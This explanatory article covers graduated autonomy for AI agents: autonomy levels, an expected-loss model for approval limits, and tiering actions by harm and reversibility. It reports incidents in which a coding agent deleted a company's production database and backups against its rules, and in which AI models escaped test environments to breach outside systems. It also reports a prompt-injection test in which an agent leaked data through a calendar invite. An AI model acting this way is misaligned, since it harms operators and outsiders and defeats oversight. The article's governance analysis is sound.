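# Graduated autonomy for AI agents: matching independence to stakes and requiring explanation before granting more

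## AI agents and the proposal to grant them autonomy in stages

Graduated autonomy is a proposal about how much an organisation should let an AI agent do without asking. At first, the agent acts alone only where a mistake would do little harm and staff could undo it. It gains more authority as evidence about its conduct builds up, including an adequate explanation of what it does and why. Companies already use agents to write software, answer customers and run office workflows, so anyone who installs one has to decide which actions still need a person's approval.

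The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that computer scientists have used it in conflicting ways since the 1970s and that leading developers still stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them by whether a large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, directs its own process and tool use. A working definition that covers both is that an AI agent is a system, built around an AI model, that chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with software tools. A tool is a function the agent can call to get information from another system or send information to it.

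### How an agent works

An online shop might have a customer-service agent with tools for reading orders, sending messages and issuing refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The shop's software assembles a text for the model, containing the complaint, the shop's instructions on refunds and a description of the three tools. The model can only produce text, so it cannot access the order database directly. Instead, it writes a short structured request that names the order-reading tool and gives the order number. Ordinary software runs the lookup and adds the result (one kettle, £35, arrived on Tuesday) to the text. The model runs again on the longer text and requests a refund. Once the confirmation comes back, the model requests a message to the customer. The loop ends when the model produces an answer with no tool request.

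Nobody at the shop wrote down that sequence of steps in advance. Older refund software follows fixed rules, which makes its behavior easier to predict than an agent's. An early mistake also affects later steps. If the first lookup returns the wrong order, the agent bases both the refund and the message on that order.

The shop can insert a check between the model's request and the software acting on it. It can refuse some requests, cap the amount, or hold the request until a person approves it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, includes such controls among the core components of an agent, alongside the model, its instructions, its memory, its tools and the logs of what it did.

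### Capability, action-space and autonomy

People often confuse an agent's capability, action-space, and autonomy. Capability is how well it does the job, such as how reliably it applies a refund policy or spots a false claim. Action-space is the set of actions it can technically take, given its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is how much it decides and does without human involvement.

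The shop can change any one of these and leave the other two alone. A better model raises capability. Disconnecting the refund tool shrinks the action-space. If the software holds every refund until an employee clicks "approve", autonomy falls, though the model is as able as it was before and the refund tool is still there. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make the same separation with a calculator. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may churn through sums in the background all day with no supervision, while an agent with many powerful tools may stop to ask its user at every turn. (They call the property that a short list of tools restricts "agency", which is close to action-space.)

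IMDA describes an agent's action-space by which systems it can reach and whether it can change them or only read them. At the shop, reading an order changes nothing, but a refund moves money, and a message can't be unsent once the customer has read it. Some newer agents have no fixed list of tools. A computer-use agent works a screen, mouse and keyboard, so its action-space includes more or less whatever a person could do at the same computer. IMDA also calls action-space "capabilities", which is unfortunate because a weak model with a refund tool can refund every customer, something even the most capable model can't do without the tool.

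In IMDA's account, autonomy has two parts. The first is how much freedom an agent's instructions leave it. Instructions can range from a detailed procedure to "use your judgement". The second is how often a person steps in. The two can vary independently, so an agent may follow a rigid script without ever asking for approval, or plan its own work but need a person to approve each refund.

### Five roles for the user

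Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is meant to operate without user involvement, and they divide it into five levels based on what is left for the user to do. The table applies these levels to the cracked kettle, with a shop employee as the user.

| Level and role of the user | What happens to the complaint | Control the level needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The employee handles it and plans every step. The agent summarises the order or drafts a reply on request. | The user does the planning, and the agent acts only on request or after approval |
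| 2. Collaborator | They split the work. The agent checks the order and drafts the message while the employee judges the photograph of the crack. | Either side can hand work to the other, and both see the same record of progress |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, but it puts open questions to the employee, such as whether the shop would rather replace the kettle. | A way to collect real feedback, beyond a yes or no |
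| 4. Approver | The agent settles the complaint alone. It stops only if it gets stuck or if the refund exceeds a limit that the shop has set. | Approval requests for consequential actions, on conditions the user can adjust |
| 5. Observer | The agent settles every complaint. The employee can read the logs. | An emergency off switch |

Neighbouring roles differ more than their names suggest. A collaborator can take over the work at any moment and edit it directly, whereas a consultant may have to send the agent a comment and wait for it to revise. The agent asks a consultant what they would like, but it asks an approver only whether an option it has already picked is all right. An observer has no control over the agent except to shut it down.

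Feng and colleagues tie some of the levels to stakes, meaning how much harm a wrong action would do and whether anyone could undo it. They think the operator role suits high-stakes work that requires expertise, and the approver role suits tasks with many small decisions, where an error does little damage and constant questions would tire the user. They concede that the observer role's risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases. The exceptions they allow are a closed environment with no effects outside it, and material so complicated that a human's intervention would make the result worse.

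The word "approval" can mislead because it applies at both low and high levels of autonomy. IMDA's shortened version of the scale has four levels. At the lowest, a human reviews and approves every action. Higher up, a human approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. An employee who must approve every refund and one who sees only refunds over £200 are both "in the loop", but the second lets the agent issue smaller refunds without review.

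It also matters who gives approval. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, whether a human or another AI agent. At the shop, that could easily be the customer, and letting her approve her own refund would be no safeguard. Staged autonomy needs an approver who is accountable for the action. Designers also can't assume that this person knows the role is theirs. Lassiter and Bent cite a user study in which participants were unsure of their own role while working with an agent, and some misunderstood when they had to take over.

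### Autonomy as a design decision

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* mainly argues that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and that autonomy doesn't simply increase as models improve. Feng and colleagues use the example of a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. They keep the request, model, tools and environment the same and describe how the agent could carry out the task at each of the five levels. A strong agent can work at a low level if it has to consult its user before each action, while a weak one can work at a high level if the task is simple and well defined.

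This argument by construction shows that the choice exists, but it does not measure how people make it. Some evidence from practice fits the argument. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary of Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew in three months from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas growth driven by capability alone would be expected to jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. The study also shows that the level of autonomy is not entirely the developer's design, because users set part of it themselves once the developer has finished. Experienced users let the agent proceed without reviewing each action more often than new users do, and they also interrupt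 it more often. These figures come from one company and cover one product for programmers, so the pattern may be different at a shop's refund desk.

Autonomy is hard to measure separately from capability. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and a standby user then becomes more involved each round until the agent passes. The agent's autonomy level is based on the least involvement it needs to pass. But an agent may need help because its developer built it to stop and ask, or because it isn't capable enough to finish alone, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two. Someone running a graduated autonomy scheme would be safer writing down the intended level for each kind of action and then checking whether the agent keeps to it.

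### Older scales of automation

The idea of grading a machine's independence is nearly fifty years old. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) examined how the operator's role in remotely controlling undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms changes with the degree of automation. Their ten-level scale ran from full human control to full automation.

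Such a line implies that the human loses whatever the machine gains. Shneiderman (2020) rejects this and puts automation and human control on separate axes, so that a system can score high on both. The shop's agent could settle hundreds of complaints unaided while a supervisor sees every refund as it happens and can halt or reverse any of them. That arrangement is hard to place on a single line. Sheridan himself later doubted that anyone could make a science of dividing work between people and machines. In a comment reprinted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

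The best-known descendant is the scale for cars in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), based on who steers and brakes, who watches the road and who takes over when something fails. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to respond when it requests help. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures, but only within limited conditions, such as a particular area or type of road.

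Two features of the car scale carry over well to agents. First, a level applies to the feature in use, not to the whole vehicle, so one car can offer Level 1 cruise control and Level 4 parking. Similarly, the shop's agent can read orders at the observer level and issue refunds at the approver level, so the agent as a whole has no single level of autonomy. Second, a level records the role the design expects a person to play, even if the person doesn't play it. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep at the wheel is still formally responsible for taking over, just as an employee who clicks "approve" without reading is still formally the approver.

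SAE International insists that its levels for cars are descriptive, that a manufacturer assigns them according to its design intent, and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. The scale does not advise manufacturers on when to move a feature to a higher level. The five roles are also descriptive. Feng and colleagues suggest where some levels fit, but they do not present their sketches as the best way to build an agent.

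### The two rules

Graduated autonomy adds the missing advice, and it is really two rules.

Under the stakes rule, the agent may act without prior approval only where an error would do little harm and staff could easily undo it. All other actions either need a person's approval or are unavailable to the agent.

Under the explanation rule, whoever controls the agent lets it act alone on a further class of actions only after getting an adequate account of what it does and why. That account might be a log of its actions or the reasons it states for them, which are very different kinds of evidence. An adequate account is necessary but not sufficient, so an agent that clearly explains a bad refund policy should not be given more authority.

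A shop could adopt the stakes rule alone, letting the agent refund up to £20 and counting its errors each month without ever asking for its reasons. Or it could adopt the explanation rule alone, letting the agent issue £5,000 refunds as soon as its explanation of how it decides them satisfied a manager. Real schemes combine the two rules unevenly. Dayos, a business software company whose practice IMDA describes, sorts IT requests into tiers by severity and reversibility. Its agent resets passwords on its own but does not make security changes. The company audits samples of the agent's recorded reasoning every two weeks, but its conditions for reconsidering the limit on security changes are better safeguards, such as real-time anomaly detection, and do not include more explanation from the agent.

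It is useful to consider the rules separately because they face different objections. If the reasons an agent gives turn out to be false, that undermines the explanation rule but not the £20 limit. If people approve whatever appears on the screen, the limit still applies, but the shop no longer has any protection on refunds above that amount.

The rules also conflict if the stakes rule sets a permanent limit, because an agent could then earn permission only for more low-stakes, reversible actions, however good its record or explanations. Graduated autonomy treats the stakes rule as a starting point and adjusts the limit based on evidence. Supporters of the proposal can still disagree about how far evidence should move the limit, and whether any amount is enough for an irreversible action.

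## The case for tying an agent's independence to the stakes

The stakes rule rests on a comparison that a company can make for one action at a time. Suppose a company has an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. It can let the agent pay an invoice alone, let the agent pay after a clerk has reviewed the payment, or withhold the task from the agent and leave it to the clerk, as before. The best option depends on five quantities:

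- b, the benefit of using the agent
- c, the cost of a human review
- p, the chance that the agent makes an error
- d, the chance that review catches an error
- L, the loss if an error goes through

L already allows for reversibility. If the agent sends $2,000 to the wrong supplier and the bank gets $1,700 back, L is $300.

When the agent acts alone, the company gains b and loses L in a fraction p of cases, so the action is worth b − pL on average. Review costs c but lets through only the errors that the clerk misses, a fraction p(1 − d) of all cases, so the action is worth b − c − p(1 − d)L. Withholding the task changes nothing, so it is worth 0.

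Say the agent saves $10 an invoice, a review costs $5, the agent gets 2% of invoices wrong, and the clerk catches 60% of its errors. As L rises, each of the three choices is best in turn:

| Choice | Average value | L = $300 | L = $500 | L = $700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | b − pL | $4.00 | $0 | −$4.00 |
| Act after review | b − c − p(1 − d)L | $2.60 | $1.00 | −$0.60 |
| Withhold | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

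Review prevents an average loss of pdL, so it is worth paying for only if pdL is more than c. The agent should therefore act alone when L is below c/(pd), which is 5/(0.02 × 0.6), or about $417. Above that, using the agent with review is better than not using it as long as the errors that review misses cost less than b − c on average. This is true until L reaches (b − c)/(p(1 − d)), which is 5/(0.02 × 0.4), or $625. The company shouldn't use the agent on invoices where an error would cost more than $625.

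Letting an agent act alone can be the wrong choice even when it is profitable. When the potential loss is $450, an unreviewed payment leaves the company $1 ahead on average, while a reviewed one leaves it $1.40 ahead.

The choice between acting, asking and holding back is older than today's agents. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It used two probability thresholds to decide whether to open the calendar, ask the user or do nothing. At worst, it opened an unwanted calendar window. *CATWAY* (2026) applies the same structure to robots, which can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse. Under the penalties the paper chose, the probability that an instruction is unsafe counts against executing it, with eighteen times the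 weight that the probability that it is clear has in favour. If there is a tie, the robot asks.

### How the limits move

| Change to the example | Act alone up to | Act after review up to |
|---|---|---|
| None | $417 | $625 |
| p falls to 1% | $833 | $1,250 |
| p rises to 4% | $208 | $313 |
| c falls to $2 | $167 | $1,000 |
| d rises to 90% | $278 | $2,500 |
| d falls to 50% or lower | $500 | Review is never the best choice |

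Halving the error rate doubles both limits, which is the basic reason for giving a more reliable agent more authority. Better or cheaper review lowers one limit and raises the other, so the company should pay for review of smaller invoices and can also use the agent on larger ones.

In general, review is the best choice for some range of losses only if c is less than bd. The error rate p cancels out of that condition, so making the agent more accurate does not fix a review process that catches too few errors for its cost. If clerks approve everything without reading it, the company is choosing between trusting the agent and not using it. The limit for acting alone rises from $417 to $500 in the last row only because review has become worse.

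*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) works through a similar case. After a failure, a robot either makes the repair that matches its own diagnosis or first asks a person, whose answer is right 80% of the time. If asking carries a penalty of 3 units, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. With a penalty of 1 unit, that threshold rises to 82%, and with a penalty of 10 units, the robot should never ask. The thresholds apply to the robot's own accuracy, so a robot that diagnoses badly should ask for help even if somebody else has built an excellent diagnostic system. Likewise, the invoice company needs its own agent's error rate on its own invoices, which could be far from the best model's score on a public test.

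A single approval limit for every kind of action is also hard to defend. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for software that reads fields from financial documents. It concludes that one confidence threshold won't generally suit fields that differ in how much harm an error does, how much review costs and how skilled the reviewer is.

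### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that the clerk corrects a caught error at no cost beyond the review and that the company still gets its $10. If the clerk instead cancels the payment and the company loses the $10, the limits become $427 and $610, so this assumption matters little here. Delay can matter much more. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) points out that LookOut made no allowance for a user who failed to answer in time, and that the choice becomes harder once waiting has a real cost. A company should include that cost in c. Reviewers may also introduce errors, for instance by changing a payment that was right.

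Judging risk by expected loss assumes risk neutrality, which means the company cares only about the average result. One loss of $100,000 then counts as no worse than a thousand losses of $100, though the single loss might close a small business. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) addresses this with two tests, allowing an agent to proceed only if its expected loss is below one limit and the probability of a large loss is below another. The second test lets a company refuse a small chance of ruin even when the expected loss is low.

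### The argument from learning

A company that has just installed an agent doesn't know its error rate, p, but can estimate it by letting the agent work where errors cost little. Suppose the agent pays 1,000 invoices on which an error costs $20. The company loses about $400 if p is 2% and about $2,000 if p is 10%. Either way, the $10,000 it saves by using the agent more than covers the loss. If an error cost $2,000 instead, the company would lose about $40,000 or $200,000. Having clerks review the first 1,000 payments would also provide evidence about p, but it would cost $5,000 and the clerks would miss two errors in five.

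This argument has two weak points. It assumes that someone will notice the mistakes, but the company learns nothing from a $20 overpayment that nobody finds. It also assumes that a good record on small invoices will carry over to large ones, which may not be true. Large payments attract fraudsters who would ignore small ones, so p may rise with the stakes.

Some organisations already work this way. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents at the oil company ExxonMobil that have less autonomy than their capability would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole job alone, but a person approves consequential repairs because an unchecked one can corrupt data that other systems use. The other only advises engineers, who review about 20,000 field reports a year, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice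 once the equipment is down a well. The company can extend an agent's authority as confidence grows and the tools for undoing mistakes improve, and it can also withdraw that authority. Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, explain how the company assigned the levels of autonomy but don't give error rates from before and after. Their account therefore shows that a large company finds the approach workable, but not that it prevents losses.

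An article on Mondaq, which publishes work by professional advisers, recommends a similar path for companies in general. It advises them to start with personal productivity tools, move on to internal back-office work, and then consider narrow sales and service agents that can hand a case to a person. It reserves complex, high-consequence uses for companies with a compelling business case and a very experienced team.

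### The argument from accountability

Companies often give employees less authority than their skill justifies. A capable accountant may still need a second signature on a large payment. Zheng and colleagues apply this to agents and argue that an agent's autonomy should never exceed the accountability the organisation is prepared to accept.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives a reason why agents may need tighter limits than staff. An employee with access to the payments system has professional obligations and could lose their job or reputation by misusing that access, but an agent faces no such penalties. An agent could match a clerk's error rate on ordinary invoices and still lack the clerk's reasons for stopping when something looks odd.

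A company can take responsibility for payments that nobody approved in advance, as it already does for payments made by ordinary software, and compensate people when one goes wrong. But the argument rules out letting an agent act where nobody has agreed to bear the loss. A company should also include other people's losses when it estimates L. If it counts its own losses and ignores those of a supplier who goes unpaid, it will set the limits too high.

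### Objections to the calculation

**The error rate is unknown.** If the invoice agent's true error rate is 4%, a company that lets it act alone up to $417 will lose an average of $6 on every unreviewed payment with a potential loss of $400. One reply is that any limit depends on a guess about p. Horvitz makes this point about designers who set thresholds by hand, and it applies to approval limits too. With c and d as above, a $100 limit is right only if the agent gets one payment in twelve wrong. A company that writes down its estimate of p can at least debate it, and can start with a pessimistic estimate and revise it as the record grows.

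These replies work for common errors but not for rare ones, because no realistic trial is long enough to measure a one-in-a-million failure. An error rate can also change while the agent stays the same. In Shajari's example, a severe market disruption undermines the evidence that justified a trading agent's authority. Where p is this uncertain, it is safer to reduce L, for instance by making the action reversible.

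Some harms can't be justified by any benefit. Suppose an agent that screens tenants might reject people because of their ethnicity. Under the formula, a large enough benefit, b, would outweigh that harm. The usual reply is to treat some requirements as constraints and apply them before the formula. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) holds that no amount of benefit can make up for a lack of authorisation, so an agent that doesn't know whether it has permission may ask for it but may not act. It also sets a maximum probability for severe losses. The formula then chooses among the remaining actions. This reply concedes a good part of the objection, because someone still has to decide which actions to forbid, and a maximum probability above zero still allows some severe harm.

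**Errors repeat at scale.** Suppose the agent pays 10,000 invoices, with p at 2% and a loss of $50 per error. If the errors are independent, about 200 payments go wrong and the company loses around $10,000. But the same model reads every invoice, so its errors may have a common cause. If there is a 2% chance that it misreads a standard format and gets every payment wrong, the average loss is still $10,000, but the company has a 2% chance of losing $500,000. The formula gives the same result for both cases, though few finance directors would consider them equal. A company can account for this by setting L to the total loss the agent could cause before someone notices. If the agent can make only 100 payments between checks, that loss is at most $5,000.

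*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a related problem, in which errors spread because the agent builds on its own unreviewed work. If errors didn't spread, the company should review every action when the expected harm from an action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and otherwise review none. When errors do spread, some review is worthwhile even if the harm from a single action is below the review cost. In the book's illustration, the company should leave 78% of actions unreviewed when the harm per action is about a third of the review cost, but only 8% when the harm is 80% of the review cost. These figures come from assumed parameters, not data.

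### Low-stakes tasks and high-stakes actions

So far the calculation has taken the stakes from the task the company assigned. Two incidents in 2026 show why that is unsafe.

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On April 24, 2026, according to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* relays his account that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with its login credentials and deleted a storage volume to fix it. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and PocketOS had given it explicit safety rules. Rental companies lost reservations, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some couldn't find records for customers who had come to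 collect their cars. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that the cloud provider, Railway, restored the data a few days later, apparently in full, though early reports had treated the last three months of it as gone. PocketOS hadn't known beforehand that anyone could recover the data.

The second case involved a much larger company. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The models had been taking a test, and OpenAI said they acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into other outside systems, and that OpenAI had missed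 several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

In both cases the assigned task looked contained, but the harm came from an action outside it. A review of the task's output would have come too late. The company needs to add up the expected loss over everything the agent can do. Suppose an ordinary error by the invoice agent costs $50, so at p = 2% the expected cost is $1 per invoice. Suppose there is also a one-in-100,000 chance per invoice that the agent deletes a payments database worth $2 million. That adds $20 to the expected cost per invoice, so an agent that seemed to earn $9 an invoice actually loses $11. The company can prevent the deletion by removing the agent's permission to delete, but not by having clerks review payments.

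The stakes rule should therefore apply to what the agent is able to do, not to its job description. This fits PocketOS well, since the agent held a permission unrelated to its task. It fits the OpenAI breach less well, because the agents got past the boundary that was supposed to limit what they could do. Feng and colleagues allowed that an agent might work without approval in a closed environment, but an environment is closed only if the agent can't find a way out, which depends partly on how capable the agent is.

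### Whether agents should ever be fully autonomous

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues take a stricter view in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), which they wrote at Hugging Face more than a year before the breach. They rank agents on five levels by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, calls tools, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, which they call fully autonomous, the model can write and run new code beyond predefined constraints.

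Their evidence is a review of agent products, marketing and research, organized by the values at stake. They find that more autonomy brings both more benefit and more risk for some values, such as efficiency. For safety, security and privacy, they conclude that risk grows as people cede control. They draw the line at agents that write their own code because, up to the fourth level, developers control which code an agent can reach and can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can cause security breaches its developers never foresaw, so nobody can set an upper limit on L in the formula.

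Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people found the error by comparing different warning systems. They favour semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, so they can accept most of a graduated scheme. But they would permanently limit an agent's autonomy, however good its record.

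Their review is better evidence that autonomy increases risk than of how much it does so, because it doesn't measure how often each harm happens or how much autonomy adds to it. The line they draw is also hard to apply. The sample program for the top level simply writes code at a user's request and runs it, which coding agents do routinely. But the written definition requires code that goes beyond predefined constraints, so a coding agent inside a secure boundary might not qualify. Much then depends on whether the boundary holds, and the breach at Hugging Face supports their position.

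Mitchell and colleagues set out a version of the opposing view, that such caution gives up large benefits. Its supporters expect artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work) to be fully autonomous, to help with problems such as climate change and hunger, and to bring large economic gains. Some also hope that strong AI would counterbalance human error. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system, and they find no clear benefit in full autonomy itself.

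Too much caution costs money. In the invoice example, when an error costs $300, a needless review wastes $1.40 per invoice, and withholding the task from the agent wastes $4. Over a million invoices, the waste is $1.4 million and $4 million respectively.

But a larger benefit doesn't by itself justify dropping review, because the limit for acting alone, c/(pd), doesn't depend on b. If the benefit per action rises from $10 to $1,000, the agent should still act alone only up to $417, while the limit for acting after review rises from $625 to about $124,000. Large benefits are a reason to use agents for high-stakes work that a person reviews.

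The benefits do count against review when review destroys them or doesn't work. If waiting for a clerk costs $100 in lost business, c rises to $105 and the limit for acting alone rises to $8,750. If reviewers catch nothing, the choice is between acting alone and withholding, and the limit becomes b/p, or $50,000 with a benefit of $1,000. The Mondaq article argues that human review is already close to failing in this way for the most advanced agents, because they are too fast and complex for a person to follow. It calls for other software to monitor such agents and report to people, and predicts that this technology will need at least another year. Until then, a company with a task that requires such an agent has to either give up the benefit or accept a risk that none of its staff can check.

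## How to classify decisions by their consequences

A company that adopts the stakes rule has to decide which of its agent's actions are low-stakes. It can do this in five steps:

1. List everything the agent is able to do.
2. Score each action by how much harm a mistake would do and how well staff could repair it.
3. Assign the action to a tier, a class of actions that all follow one rule on autonomy.
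4. Test whether the assignments are right and whether the software enforces them.
5. Review them on a fixed date, and sooner if something changes.

Three tiers are enough for most companies. The agent acts alone in Tier 1, needs a person's approval in Tier 2, and can't take Tier 3 actions. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has a different middle tier, in which the agent goes ahead but notifies an operator.

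### Listing actions in their context

The list should cover every action the agent's tools and permissions allow, since PocketOS lost its database to an action that nobody had assigned. Each entry should describe an action by the tool, the details the agent fills in, and the people and systems it affects. For example, the shop's refund tool can return £15 to the card that paid for the kettle or send £900 to a bank account that a stranger typed into a chat window. *OpenAI Agent Design Patterns*, a set of notes on OpenAI's advice to developers, describes rating each tool as low, medium or high risk by its reversibility, access level and financial impact. This is a quick way to start, but it would give both refunds the same rating. Younesi (2026) points out in *Do I Need the Cloud?* that two similar requests can differ in a single detail and have quite different effects.

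A rating for the whole agent is coarse, and a rating for the model gives the company very little information. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) argues for assessing a deployment, meaning a particular model with its tools, credentials, surroundings and accountable owner. The same product carries different risks in a test environment with read-only access than in a live system it can change.

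For each deployment, Hsu and colleagues list which classes of action the agent may and may not take. Their twelve classes begin with reading and drafting, then continue through internal records, messages to outsiders, moving money, and filing documents with a regulator. The last two are changing access or infrastructure, and creating other agents or giving them credentials. These come after even an irreversible payment because they increase what the agent can do next.

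A tool can also do more than its name suggests. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested office agents by planting malicious instructions in the material they read. One defence removed the agent's email tool, and the standard check then found no successful attacks. But in one run the agent had sent the material to the attacker's address in a calendar invitation. A list of that agent's actions would need two entries for creating a calendar event, one for inviting colleagues and one for inviting outsiders.

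### Six factors to score

Four factors describe the harm that a wrong action could do. Severity is the worst plausible result for the person most affected, before anyone tries to undo it. Financial loss is the easiest harm to score, but *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) lists ten kinds of harm from agents, including harm to privacy, health, emotional well-being, reputation and fair treatment. A scorer can check each action against such a list.

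One criterion is the number of people a single mistake could affect. A wrong refund affects one customer, while a wrong price on the website affects everyone who buys at that price.

An action affects legal rights if it grants, denies or ends something a person is legally entitled to. Refusing a refund costs the shop nothing, but it may deny a customer money she is owed. If the law classifies a decision as high-risk, the company can't use its own score to classify it as lower-risk.

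Outsiders are people who don't run the agent and didn't choose to deal with it, such as a neighbour whose address the agent gives to a courier. They never agreed to the risk, and their losses don't appear in the shop's accounts.

The other two factors describe recovery. Reversibility is how fully, quickly and cheaply staff can undo the effects. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides actions into read-only, reversible, compensable and irreversible. Staff can't take back a compensable action, but the company can make up for it, for instance by paying a customer for a missed delivery. IMDA adds that a change may be hard to reverse because it triggers an obligation. For example, staff can easily delete a sales record, but the shop may still owe the buyer the goods.

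The time it takes to notice an error matters because staff can only undo errors they know about. A refund that the shop can cancel only within a day is irreversible in practice if the accounts team checks refunds once a month.

The shop could score each factor from 1 to 3. The amounts here are illustrative, and a bank or hospital would need different ones.

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
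| Severity | Up to £20, or brief inconvenience | £20 to £1,000, distress, or a leak of ordinary personal data | Over £1,000, injury, or a leak of sensitive data |
| People affected | One | 2 to 50 | More than 50 |
| Legal rights | No effect | Denies or delays a right that the person can still enforce | Ends a right, or creates a duty that nobody can cancel |
| Outsiders | No effect | Inconvenience | A loss they can't refuse or easily recover |
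| Reversibility | Staff can undo it fully within minutes | Staff can undo part of it, or need someone else to cooperate | Nobody can undo it |
| Time to notice | Within a day | Later, but while staff can still undo it | Too late to undo it, or never |

The harm score is the highest of the first four, and the recovery score is the higher of the last two. Taking the highest keeps one serious problem from being hidden by several minor ones. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that adding scores would make a harmless agent with many tools look dangerous. It gives a read-only internal tool a weight of 0.5 and an irreversible one, such as a wire transfer, a weight of 5. Forty read-only internal tools would then score 20, four times as much as one wire transfer tool.

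The two scores together give a tier:

| | Recovery 1 | Recovery 2 | Recovery 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 1, within narrow limits |
| Harm 2 | Tier 1, with a cap | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Harm 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |

In an opinion article for Financial Express, Arun, the chief technology officer of the IT company Wipro, proposes a simpler grid with two levels of consequence and two of reversibility. It allows some autonomy on high-consequence actions that are easy to reverse, if the company limits its exposure and has robust detection and rollback. The shop's grid requires approval for those actions.

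Zhang and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation with 20 rounds of 120,000 actions and the same computing budget for checks throughout. When the checks went to the actions most likely to be wrong, 14.75% of tasks included a seriously harmful error. When the allocation also considered consequences and matched the kind of check to the action's reversibility, the figure fell to 7.02%. Without that matching, it was 15.53%. The results support scoring both harm and recovery, but they can't be used to predict how much safer a company would be, because the simulation assumed how well each kind of check works.

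### Impact and likelihood

IMDA's framework separates factors that affect impact, or how bad a failure would be, from factors that affect likelihood. IMDA uses them to decide whether a whole use case suits an agent, but most also apply to single actions.

| Factors that affect impact | Factors that affect likelihood |
|---|---|
| How much error the field and the use case tolerate | How much autonomy the agent has |
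| Access to sensitive data | Complexity of the task |
| Access to external systems | Exposure to external systems |
| Whether the agent can change things or only read them, and how wide a range of actions it has | Whether an outside company supplies or runs the agent |
| Reversibility | Complexity of the system, for instance several agents that hand work to each other |

An agent can leak data into external systems or overload them, and text from those systems can manipulate the agent.

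The shop's scores measure only impact, because likelihood changes with every new model or set of instructions, while a wrong £900 payment costs £900 whichever model makes it. Autonomy is also on the likelihood list. If the scores included likelihood, a company might give an action a low score because the agent currently has little autonomy, then use that score to justify giving the agent more.

After assigning an action to a tier, the company can use likelihood to decide how tightly to limit it within that tier. Younesi's system takes roughly this approach. It estimates the chance that a small model's next step is wrong and requires more confidence before allowing steps that change or destroy something. Anyone can write to the shop's agent, so its exposure is high, and the shop might start with a £10 limit on unreviewed refunds instead of £20.

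### The Dayos case

IMDA's framework describes how the software company Dayos set up its tiers. Dayos replaced ServiceNow, which it had used for internal IT requests, with an agent built on its own platform, Hero. The agent reads each request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person.

Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on three questions. How bad would a mistake be? Can anyone undo the action? Is it realistic for a person to review each step? The scores put each type of ticket in one of three tiers:

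| Tier and share of tickets | Stakes | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | It proposes a solution and adjusts it until the user confirms. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a sample of the recorded reasoning every two weeks. |
| Tier 2, 30% | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to links between systems, failed connections | It checks logs, queries other systems, identifies a probable cause and proposes a fix. A qualified engineer must approve the fix before anything happens. |
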